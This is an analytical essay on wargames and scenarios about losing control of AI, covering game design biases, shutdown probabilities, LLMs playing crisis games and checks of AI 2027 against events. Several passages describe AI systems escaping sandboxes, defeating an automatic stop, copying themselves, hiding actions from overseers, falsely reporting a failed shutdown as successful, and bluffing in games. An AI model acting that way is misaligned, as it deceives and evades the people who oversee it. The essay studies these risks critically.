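In 2002 the organisers of an American military exercise openly gave a defeated side its power back. The exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, cost $250 million, involved 13,500 service members and was meant to test new ideas about fighting wars with better information and faster decisions. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs it from interviews and the official report. The American side, Blue, faced Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf region. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red's forces.

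Blue sent Red an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so he struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. The simulation counted 19 American ships as sunk, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper said the attack took five or maybe ten minutes.

The exercise's commander, General Buck Kernan, had real troops waiting at several bases to practise a landing. They were available for only 36 hours, so he told the control group, which ran the exercise, to refloat the ships. According to Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the control group based the official losses on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

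The control group later forbade Red to fire at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops, and told it to place its air defences in the open where Blue could destroy them. From 29 July, the exercise director also gave instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper was still called the Red commander, but somebody else was making the important decisions. He complained to Kernan, then told his team to follow the chief of staff and stepped down. If an AI were quietly replacing a president's orders, the president might take longer to find out.

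There is a reasonable case for restoring the fleet. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) argues that the simulation had moved the ships to match the positions of real ones, which put them much closer to shore than they would have been in wartime and made them easy for Van Riper to hit. It concedes that the official report doesn't give this as the cause of the loss. But even if the attack was fair, stopping there would have wasted most of a three-week exercise. Blue's commander, General B. B. Bell, said that everyone learned a great lesson from the defeat, and his team used it to fend off later attacks.

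The organisers' mistake was to overstate the results afterwards. Officials told the press that the exercise had validated every major concept, but according to the official report, which the public couldn't read for years, the controllers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted". Playing on after a defeat can teach people something, but it can't show that the plan would have worked the first time.

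In an exercise the year before, Unified Vision 2001, controllers told Van Riper that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers assumed that future sensors would find them. The facilitator of an AI game would make the same kind of assumption by announcing that investigators had found every copy of an escaped model. The announcement may be a useful way to move on to the next question, such as how to rebuild, as long as nobody later treats it as evidence that investigators could find every copy.

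### Five measures that must all succeed

An unspoken assumption about whether people carry out orders can decide the outcome of a game. Suppose containing an escaped AI takes five steps. The president's order has to reach the right agencies, cloud companies have to obey it, investigators have to identify every machine the AI is using, foreign governments have to switch off those on their territory, and all of this has to happen before the AI moves again. If the steps are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, the plan has a 59% chance of working (0.9⁵). If the chance for each step is 50%, the plan's chance falls to 3% (0.5⁵).

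If a facilitator rolls only for the investigators, at 50%, and treats the other four steps as certain, the humans win half the time. If the facilitator rolls for all five steps at 50%, the humans win about one game in 32. Players could make the same moves in both versions and reach opposite conclusions about whether shutdown works.

These percentages are invented, and the 3% figure assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If all five depend on the same communications system, they may succeed or fail together, and the overall chance could be close to 50%. People can also try again. With two independent attempts at each step, the chance per step rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that all five succeed rises to 24%. But a second attempt takes time, which the AI could use to make more copies.

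The calculation is very different if any one of the five measures would be enough. This might be true of an AI that depends on a single data centre, because people could stop the AI by cutting the power, disconnecting the network or sending in the police.

| Chance that each measure works | All five must work | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | More than 99.9% |
| 70% | 17% | 99.8% |
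| 50% | 3% | 97% |

Two people may therefore agree about how reliable governments and companies are but disagree about whether an escaped AI would be easy or nearly impossible to stop, mainly because they disagree about whether people have to find every copy. A facilitator also has to take a position on this, and explaining it in the debrief would help players.

### Biases towards losing

Other features of these games make a loss of control more likely than it should be. One is that many of their designers are already worried about AI and want others to share their concern, which gives them a reason to make human control fail. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*, an early proposal for a role-playing game about an AI takeover, expresses the hope that such games could noticeably increase awareness of AI risk and preparedness for it. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* sets the goal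 of teaching the public how severe the problem is by letting them watch an AI shift the balance of power.

RAND chose its topic for different reasons. Smith and colleagues say they focused on the risk of losing control because it could be so large, even though it is unclear how it would happen. That is a good reason to run the exercise, but it also means that the rogue agents in Robot Insurgency were part of the problem given to the players, so their appearance isn't a finding about how likely such agents are.

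Many of the players are worried too. People from the AI field were the majority in most of the Intelligence Rising games. They probably know more about AI than others, but they may also arrive with a definite idea of how the story should end.

The fast pace of AI progress in these games is another source of bias. The Intelligence Rising team deliberately makes progress fast, and the AI Futures Project's exercise follows the fast pace of AI 2027. This is understandable, because a game has to fit into an afternoon, but it leaves companies little time to study one model before the next arrives, and governments little time to pass a law or train inspectors.

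In Robot Insurgency, AI also advances faster than network defenses. Within 12 to 18 months, AI agents become capable of taking over factories around the world, but the players have to assume that computer networks are about as vulnerable as they are today. AI that good at breaking into networks could presumably help defend them too, as LING MAO does in RAND's own Cyber Surprise scenario.

The person playing the AI may also want an interesting game. Adler thought he had perhaps the most interesting role, a chance to see what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. A player might scheme more than the character would because helpfully answering questions for four hours would be dull. We don't know how large this effect is, and people playing AIs have also shown restraint, as in the game where misaligned AIs refused to build their successors.

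Generous rulings about persuasion also help the AI. Having one person play the president is a shortcut that helps both the AI and the humans. The AI has to persuade only that person, and a shutdown order can take effect as soon as the president gives it.

Adding a cabinet, courts and slow officials would make both the order and the advice less effective, so we can't tell in advance whether a more realistic government would make humans more likely to keep control. It might depend on whether they need to act quickly to stop the AI or resist its advice over several months.

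Players' opinions can also decide how a game ends. In the Washington game, the players assessed the situation, largely agreed that the rogue AI would win, and concluded that they had lost. The essay describes a room full of famous AI thinkers and current or former officials. They may have been right, but a group that expected superintelligence to depend on large data centres might have looked at a few hidden computers and declared victory. The essay says that the outcome seems to depend on what the AI is up against.

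So the game probably made it too easy for the humans to carry out the shutdown, and may have made the one surviving copy too capable afterwards. These errors concern different questions, so we can't assume that they cancel out. An organiser who wanted to learn about either would have to vary the two assumptions separately.

### What organisers could change

The simplest improvement would be to measure the assumption. At the end of each turn, players could privately write down how likely they think it is that their orders will be carried out and that their role will still have real power next turn. The facilitator would estimate the same two things, and the organisers could compare the answers in the debrief. Asking would probably make players more suspicious, so the organisers could question half the groups during the game and the other half only afterwards.

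Organisers could also let orders fail silently. The facilitator would roll dice out of sight and tell the player only what the character's staff would report. If the AI wrote that report, it might claim that a failed shutdown had succeeded. The secret defection check in Intelligence Rising similarly hides broken promises, but no AI game seems to have tried silent failure as a general rule for players' orders.

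Facilitators could easily make too many orders fail. If every order failed, players would learn only that the facilitator was against them. Compton and colleagues describe how experts at the Naval War College meet before a game to agree on the chances of common combat outcomes, which adjudicators look up during play. The organisers of an AI exercise could prepare a similar table, with entries such as the chance that a cloud company cuts off a customer within a day of being told to. They would have much less evidence than naval officers have about missiles, but players could see the guesses afterwards and argue with them, which they can't do with an unstated assumption.

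Some players have already taken roles with little power. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes an exercise in Warsaw in September 2025 for 19 leaders of the animal movement. Moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts to protect animals. They struggled to use mass mobilisation, one of their standard tactics, because governments cracked down on it and worried about unrest as war became more likely. The players learned that they could make good moves and still have little influence.

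Still, they represented a movement that has limited power today. A harder test would be to start players in powerful roles and take the power away during the game. For example, a prime minister could keep chairing meetings while officials increasingly followed the AI's advice instead. The organisers would see how many turns it took the player to notice. The player might find this unpleasant, so the organisers would have to explain beforehand that roles can lose their power, without saying which ones.

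Hidden information is the best-tested remedy. The AI Futures Project's exercise hides the AI's goals, and the Davis Center's *Race Against AI* describes a case from Red Horizon, a crisis exercise for senior leaders in government, the military and industry. Red Horizon puts up to 70 participants into four teams, representing the United States, China, Russia and NATO, and gives them confidential briefings. In 2018, an AI incident brought the American team close to starting a global nuclear war. Until the final debrief, the other three teams knew nothing about it and thought they had spent a Saturday afternoon on lively negotiations.

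The exercise shows that most players can finish a game without realising how close they came to disaster. Those three teams could hardly have been expected to discover the secret, so their ignorance isn't a sign of carelessness. Hiding so much takes a lot of work. Red Horizon uses dozens of specialists, whereas a RAND exercise is meant to be simple enough to repeat many times.

More varied groups of players could help with biases in both directions. An official who has seen agencies ignore instructions might question whether an order would be carried out, and a network engineer might know which machines an AI couldn't easily reach. RAND already invites a mixture of people, but Smith and colleagues don't say which group noticed the problem with communications. That detail would be worth publishing, although it would only suggest what kind of player is likely to notice, because they also changed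 the scenario slightly between runs.

Finally, an AI system could play the AI. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on a related test. In November 2025, the institute held a wargame about an Arctic crisis with NATO defence attachés to see whether an AI system could credibly play a hostile state. In an exercise about losing control, such a system might consider how to interfere with each order the humans gave, which a person can't do in half an hour. It also wouldn't get bored playing a character with no reason to scheme. But a model trained on many stories about rogue AI might act one out anyway. Organisers could check for this by giving it a well-behaved character in some games and seeing whether it still tried to take over.

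## What participants and readers learn, and how good the evidence is

The people who run these games mostly say that players learn from them, and few claim to predict the future. Players often say they did learn something. Adler, for instance, left one session with a different view of AI risk. But some of the reported lessons are much easier to check than others.

### What players take away

Players may learn how governments and companies affect each other. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising write that they believe the game has effectively exposed players to the complexities of governing AI. The players' own views would be better evidence, but a study of participants by Mani and colleagues was still forthcoming when the journal *Futures* published the facilitators' paper in February 2025, and it does not seem to have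 appeared since.

A good study of participants would have to separate what they learned about the world from what they learned about the game's rules. A player may leave Intelligence Rising convinced that agreements to pause AI usually fail. That could well be true, but the game's facilitator privately gives every party a chance to cheat.

Games can also give players a feeling for how fast events might move, which is hard to get from a graph, but the designers choose the speed. Half an hour stands for two years in Intelligence Rising but for three months at most in the AI Futures Project's exercise. Players would probably feel hurried at either rate, because half an hour is too little time to make a country's decisions for either period. A game about the spread of railways could produce the same feeling if each turn covered a decade. Players learn what it is like to decide with too little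 time, but the belief that AI will leave us so little time needs other evidence.

The lists of missing capabilities that officials produced in RAND's exercises are easier to check. For example, somebody can ask the people responsible whether a government has a tested way to disconnect a power company from the internet. The answer is useful even if the scenario that prompted the question is far-fetched. But it doesn't show whether the capability is worth paying for, which depends on how likely the emergency is and whether disconnecting the company would help.

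Changes in players' estimates of risk are the hardest lessons to interpret. We mostly hear about them from players who wrote about their experience, and players whose opinions didn't change have less to write about. If nobody recorded the estimates before the game, we also can't tell how much they changed. Even a large change could make an estimate less accurate.

A longer game may not teach more. One player who had tried both thought they had maybe learned about as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame as from more than six hours of the AI Futures Project's exercise. If that is typical, organisers could reach many more people with short games. But the player had apparently done the longer exercise first, which could bias the comparison either way. It left them less to learn from the short game but also made that game easier to follow.

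Organisers could test what a game teaches by randomly dividing volunteers into three groups. One would play immediately, another would read a two-page account of somebody else's game, and the third would wait. All three would answer the same questions a week later and again after three months. If the readers did as well as the players, playing would have added little. Researchers have studied players' learning in other fields. For example, a 2020 study of a climate change game at Linköping University found that the game made players more aware of the need to adapt. But a game can raise awareness whether or not it is accurate, so an AI study should also ask questions that have right answers.

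### Why a game's outcome is not a forecast

If humans keep control in three of four games and we treat those games as a random sample, the long-run share of human victories could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. More games would narrow this range only slowly. If the AI Futures Project had recorded 15 human victories in 30 games, the range would still be about 31% to 69%.

The games aren't a random sample. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the players in the conference sessions hadn't met before, while the other sessions involved existing groups. Colleagues may trust each other's promises more easily than strangers do. If one group agrees on a pause and another doesn't, we can't tell whether the cause was the strategic situation, the way the facilitator presented it, or the players.

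In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, point out that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming but would be unacceptable in other sciences. They sympathise with the organisers, because games with human players are expensive and players' physical and mental state changes from day to day. They also think games give players a strong bias towards action that real life doesn't. In an AI game, this bias could lead a player either to order an early shutdown or to deploy a system that a real executive would have left alone for another month.

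More sessions wouldn't solve the problem of adjudication. In the invented game at the beginning, the facilitator gave the security team a one-in-three chance of finding the model's copies. If she ran the game a thousand times, the team would find them in about 333 games. That result would only reflect the odds she chose, so she would learn nothing about real security teams.

### A crisis game run as an experiment

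A game can provide better evidence about how one particular fact affects people's decisions. *Algorithmic Stability* reports an attempt to do this by CSIS, an American think tank. In early 2023, CSIS ran two crisis games as a randomised trial with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups in separate rooms. It gave one group information about how much AI Purple used in its military and government, and left the other uncertain.

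Everything else was the same. Purple's moves followed a script that became more aggressive in each of the three rounds, whatever Green did, though the players didn't know this. They chose from menus of 24 options, so the researchers could count and compare their responses. RAND's Robot Insurgency lacked these experimental controls.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference in the players' overall strategy, the pressure they applied at first, the parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or the risk of nuclear war they expected in either of the last two rounds. The one exception was in the last round, when players who were uncertain about Purple's AI chose more aggressive conventional attacks.

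The first five results don't show that knowing about a rival's AI makes no difference. If 30% of informed officials and 60% of uncertain ones would choose an aggressive response, a standard test with 14 or 15 people in each group would detect that large gap only about a third of the time. The exception is also weak evidence, because six independent comparisons with no real effects would still have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have changed several answers.

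CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and a wider range of players. But its experiment can't support its claim that AI "does not pose risks on its own", because humans made every decision and no AI in the trial could disobey. The trial varied what players knew about a rival's AI. A trial about human control could use the same design but vary something more relevant, such as whether players learn that AI helped write the intelligence briefing they are reading.

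### How scenarios change readers' estimates

A scenario can change what readers expect, even though they don't have to decide anything. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years testing experts' predictions. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1, as they should. He then split the question into detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average.

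The excess matters because it may not be spread evenly. Suppose someone initially gives a break-up of Canada a 30% chance. After considering several vivid ways it could happen, they give those scenarios a total of 90% and the scenarios in which Canada survives a total of 68%. These add up to 158%, so they scale everything down to make 100%. The chance of a break-up is now 57% (0.90 ÷ 1.58), nearly double their first estimate, although they have learned nothing new about Canada.

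The effect was strongest among experts Tetlock called foxes, who combine many small ideas and are willing to change their minds. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Foxes normally predicted better than those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, but after working through the scenarios and scaling their answers down, the foxes were no more accurate. Open-minded people may therefore be the most vulnerable to this effect, perhaps because they can find a reason to believe each story.

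Someone who reads a lot of AI scenarios could easily overestimate the chance of losing control. They can picture an AI taking over through a company's research department, as in *AI 2027*, through trusted advisers or through a sudden wave of assassinations. Fewer detailed stories show AI remaining an ordinary tool, because little happens in them. The reader may therefore end up with a long list of disasters, each of which seems to deserve a few per cent, and a single entry for everything else. A simple precaution is to write down the overall chance of losing control before reading, then check whether the chances of the separate routes add up to more than that. If they do, the reader has to decide whether the first number was too low or the later ones are too high.

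An increase in how likely a future seems isn't always an error. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported two experiments on how scenarios affect people's confidence ranges, meaning the limits between which they feel fairly sure the answer lies. He concluded that scenarios seem to help by using one bias against another. People tend to find a detailed story too believable, but they also tend to be too sure of their own forecasts, so a story about a future they had ruled out can make them appropriately less certain. A reader who is 90% sure that AI will automate programming between 2035 and 2045 might widen that range after reading *AI 2027*. This would be an improvement if the original range was too narrow, even if the story's dates are wrong.

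Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran three field experiments for *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2017). They found that using several scenarios made experts neither more nor less confident overall, but that experts' opinion of an investment changed according to how well it did in the scenario they were considering.

Officials' support for AI control policies may also depend on which scenario they read, and an official who reads only one is in effect letting its author choose the policy. A minister who has just read the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, may think that money for shutdown tools is well spent. The same minister might think it wasted after reading the 2026 version, in which Agent-4 has already copied itself around the world.

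Reading both an optimistic and a pessimistic story may not be enough. In an experiment on business forecasting, people who received best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past sales made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions than people who saw only the sales. They seemed to focus on whichever scenario fitted the latest sales figure and discount the other. A reader of AI scenarios might likewise find a takeover more plausible in the week after an impressive new model comes out. These experiments were about politics and business, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for AI. Training may also help. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament taught participants to imagine more possible futures, but also to check that their probabilities didn't add up to more than 1.

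### Language models as players

A language model can play hundreds of games in a few hours, which removes the problem of small samples. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models play as people do by comparing three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They recommended rules for using a new AI weapon, but in the second move the president used it regardless of their advice, and it killed Chinese militia members by mistake.

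GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the most capable model resembled them least. Each model also simulated discussions between team members, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as a "farcical harmony". Making the imaginary players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths had no significant effect. These models are now several generations old, but organisers should check newer ones for the same weakness. A model that makes its characters agree politely can't show how a divided vote might go, such as the committee's 6–4 split in *AI 2027*.

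Hogan and Brennen, however, found that changing the instructions for two national leaders from peaceful to hawkish had a large effect on how often war broke out. The two results may be compatible, because Hogan and Brennen gave each leader a goal, such as avoiding war at all costs, whereas Lamparth and colleagues changed the personalities of people on a team whose priorities the president had already set. A stated goal may affect a model's behavior more than a character description does.

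Results also depend on which model is used. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a comparison of seven models across 400 international scenarios, in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also describes a 14-day crisis game with eight simulated countries, in which every model escalated at first.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and privately chose an action that could differ from what it had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

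Deadlines reversed the results. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%. These percentages come from few games. Claude won eight and lost four overall, so each of its rates must come from just six. Still, GPT-5.2 had seemed passive without deadlines but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to run out of time. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have wrongly expected it to stay passive.

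League and Dawson tried a similar game and at first got a different result. Two nuclear powers with an old border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. In those runs the models set their own aims. When League and Dawson instead told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They suspect that escalation comes more from the goals in a game than from the models. Other researchers blame how much of the training data is about threats and deterrence. But League and Dawson played only a few runs of each version, and their models described moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a list. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the goals and the type of move separately.

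A game at the National Security Institute fits their suspicion. The institute had ChatGPT play Russia in the Arctic against 15 NATO defence attachés, with instructions that included a penalty for escalation. Over five turns the model made no nuclear threat. It blocked inspectors with armed coast guard ships, invented a legal justification and released staged film footage, which divided the attachés over how to respond. Experts on Russia found its play plausible in many ways but too logical and measured for the Kremlin, and complained that it didn't properly explain its choices. One game is weak evidence, but if instructions also shape how models play a rogue AI, organisers could make the AI patient or reckless by changing a few lines of the instructions, and a takeover in the game would be partly their doing.

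### What many runs could show about human control

Repeating a game with the same model doesn't remove the model's biases. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight. With a thousand runs, chance would shift a result by only about three percentage points. But if a model playing the president ordered a shutdown in 900 of them, we still wouldn't know what a real president would do. To find out, somebody has to compare the model with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) tests several models in geopolitical simulations from teaching and professional settings, and those settings seem a sensible place to look for human results.

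Models may also repeat a story they know instead of reasoning about the situation in the game. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened before. Similarly, a model playing OpenBrain might hold a committee vote in October 2027 because the published scenario includes one then. Organisers could change the company, the dates and the balance of power step by step until the model stopped following the published plot.

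Models are more useful for finding out how a game's rules affect play. No team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns, and it is unclear whether the race or the scoring caused this. Organisers could cheaply run the game with models a few hundred times under each of several scoring systems to look for a difference, then test the most promising versions with people.

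When a model plays an AI system, its behaviour is also direct evidence about that model, which a human in the role can't provide. But it may not be the kind of behaviour that matters for loss of control. Payne reports that models attempted deception without being told to. However, they had to give a public signal and choose a private action, so they had the chance to bluff every turn. They were also bluffing an enemy, as human leaders do in a crisis. Losing control of AI would involve a model deceiving the people it works for, and a model that bluffs an enemy might not do that.

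An open-source simulation from 2026 deals more directly with AI companies. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, in which a company can take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor. Panels of three models check the moves and judge how the companies and the world are doing.

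The builders ran the simulation dozens of times, with each run covering three simulated years. A breakthrough in understanding AI encouraged companies to be more open, while partial nationalisation encouraged them to gather resources. The companies could always message each other, and runs in which they did had higher scores for the world's prosperity. But the outcome also depended heavily on how the builders weighted the scores. The models communicated more honestly and showed more restraint in the race when good behaviour counted for more, so it is hard to say whether they were cooperating or just trying to win.

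The companies in this simulation always tell the truth about their actions, which rules out the secret cheating that usually undermined pauses in Intelligence Rising. The models play the companies, but nobody plays the AI systems the companies are building. Those systems can't disobey, and no company can choose to switch one off, so the question of who controls them never comes up. The simulation's designers could raise that question by giving each company a second model to play its AI, with goals the first model can't see, and counting how often the company finds out in time to stop the AI.

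## How the depictions compare with events

Later events can sometimes show whether a game's assumptions are right, which repeated runs of the game cannot do. By December 2026, some of the dates in these games and stories had passed. That year, an AI company paused work on its strongest models, and a government forced another company to withdraw two models. Most of the dated claims are about how fast AI would improve, so much more can be checked about the pace of AI progress than about human control.

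### A schedule set fast for effect

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would come away thinking that progress might be quicker than they had expected. The fast schedule also kept world politics familiar, because nobody had to invent several decades of elections and alliances. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the designers admit, with some chagrin, that the exaggerated schedule turned out to be more accurate than their estimates.

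The game's technology tree seems to match events closely, though this is hard to check. The designers judge it a reasonable model of progress up to 2024, but they do not list its predictions alongside what happened. Each turn lasts two years, so an advance could come a year late and still fall in the right turn.

The game matches events less closely on who would build the technology. Its companies are giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but the designers concede that small startups produced the most innovative systems. They picked Microsoft mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The difference matters for control because if a startup depends on a larger firm's computers, that firm could also stop the startup's models.

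A fast schedule would have matched events well in these years, whatever the reason for choosing it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. The designers of Intelligence Rising beat many forecasters with a schedule they had chosen for its effect on players, so its accuracy is little reason to trust the game's account of how governments behave.

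### AI 2027's forecasts

*AI 2027* can reasonably be judged against events because its stated goal was predictive accuracy, though its timing was not expected to be exact. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. That leaves about a one in five chance of events moving faster, so from the start they were more likely to run somewhat behind the scenario.

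An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), put real events about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged their own work more harshly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimating that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would take 49 months and arrive in May 2029.

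The table combines some of their results with a later grading from August 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a test of fixing real software faults.

| Forecast | In AI 2027 | What happened | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Loose |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Close |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Loose |
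| Lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | Loose |
| China's best models, mid-2026 | About 6 months behind | About 7 months behind | Close |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August | Absent |

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting all 15 equally would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

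A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the total relied on benchmarks and data centres, while AI's actual speed-up of research had scored only 17%. One of the scenario's authors replied that nobody can observe this speed-up directly. The score was so low mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in April 2025, when the story begins. The story therefore started with AI more useful than it really was.

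In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in the calculation, which no longer included some old predictions, such as the mid-2025 benchmark scores, that had been among the least accurate.

The AI 2027 team judged the scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) likewise reports that programming agents advanced enormously while consumers showed little interest in agents that browse or shop for them. AI 2027 had also predicted this weak uptake. The chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. The largest numerical error was in the prediction of how much the public would care about AI, though the team suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this.

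METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of AI 2027, whereas the earlier comparison had put events behind the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. They all now expect AI to become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI.

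Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that redactions removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Being five months ahead on one measure at one company also doesn't mean that the scenario as a whole is ahead of schedule.

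The scenario's writers have changed their forecasts repeatedly. In January 2026, *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, tportal's Croatian account of a *Guardian* article, reported that they had moved their forecast for fully autonomous programming to around the early 2030s. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April Kokotajlo's median for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030. Kokotajlo's revisions leave much less reason to dismiss the scenario on the grounds that its dates are slipping.

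The critics quoted in January raised other objections. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, argued that an AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the real world, and that inertia slows deep changes in society. Faster research inside Anthropic doesn't refute Murray's argument, because a company can speed up its own work long before ministries and armies change how they operate.

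The record so far also doesn't cover the part of AI 2027 in which people lose control. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and the committee votes in October. The forecasts whose dates have passed concern the conditions for those events. The leading American companies are much closer together than in the story, so the AI Futures Project's later scenario, in which two rivals are a month behind the leader, is the better guide on this point. The companies' security is also weaker than in the story. OpenBrain could keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by this stage, but the AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached that level, because they aren't yet secure against current AI agents.

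### A company that paused

An incident at OpenAI on September 20, 2026 demonstrated this weakness. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, got around the network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot for help with its task. An automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

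OpenAI's pause is only loosely comparable to the decisions in Intelligence Rising, where no team in 43 games delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. Those teams had finished AI that they could win by deploying, whereas OpenAI was interrupting work on unfinished models and could keep selling its existing products. OpenAI also knew that it could end the pause once it had closed the gap and tested the repair. A team that suspects its finished AGI has the wrong goals may not know what evidence would settle the question.

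The pause also took little time. Eleven days is about 1.5% of a two-year turn, so a company in Intelligence Rising could have paused for this long several times without any player hearing of it. Eleven days is a more serious loss from a two-month lead, nearly a fifth of it, but OpenAI could reasonably hope to make that up.

A better comparison is with the games in which teams agreed to stop development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS. The facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic. OpenAI has now shown that a company in a close race will stop briefly without an agreement. This doesn't show whether a company would stop for a year, or hold back a finished model that was clearly better than its competitors'.

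Even that second case would be hard to interpret, because deployment is a single moment in the game, while real companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A company could postpone a public release for safety reasons and still use the model to do its research, which is roughly what OpenBrain does with Agent-4.

The incident itself partly resembles the escapes in the scenarios. OpenAI had assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. This closely matches the habit of taking for granted that a control will work when needed. OpenAI had also had a warning in July, when models it was testing broke out of an isolated test area and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*,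 OpenAI then cut back the connections that models might exploit but kept some for uses such as logging. When it later set AI agents to attack these remaining services, they found weaknesses in almost every one.

But nothing in the OpenAI case matches what usually comes next in the scenarios, where the AI resists human control. The September agent sought help with a search task, and the run did not resume after staff ended it. Nova, in the Centre for Future Generations' scenario, copies itself onto rented servers, and Agent-4 hides its actions from the people who might switch it off. The OpenAI case therefore can't show whether people would regain control of an AI that was trying to prevent it.

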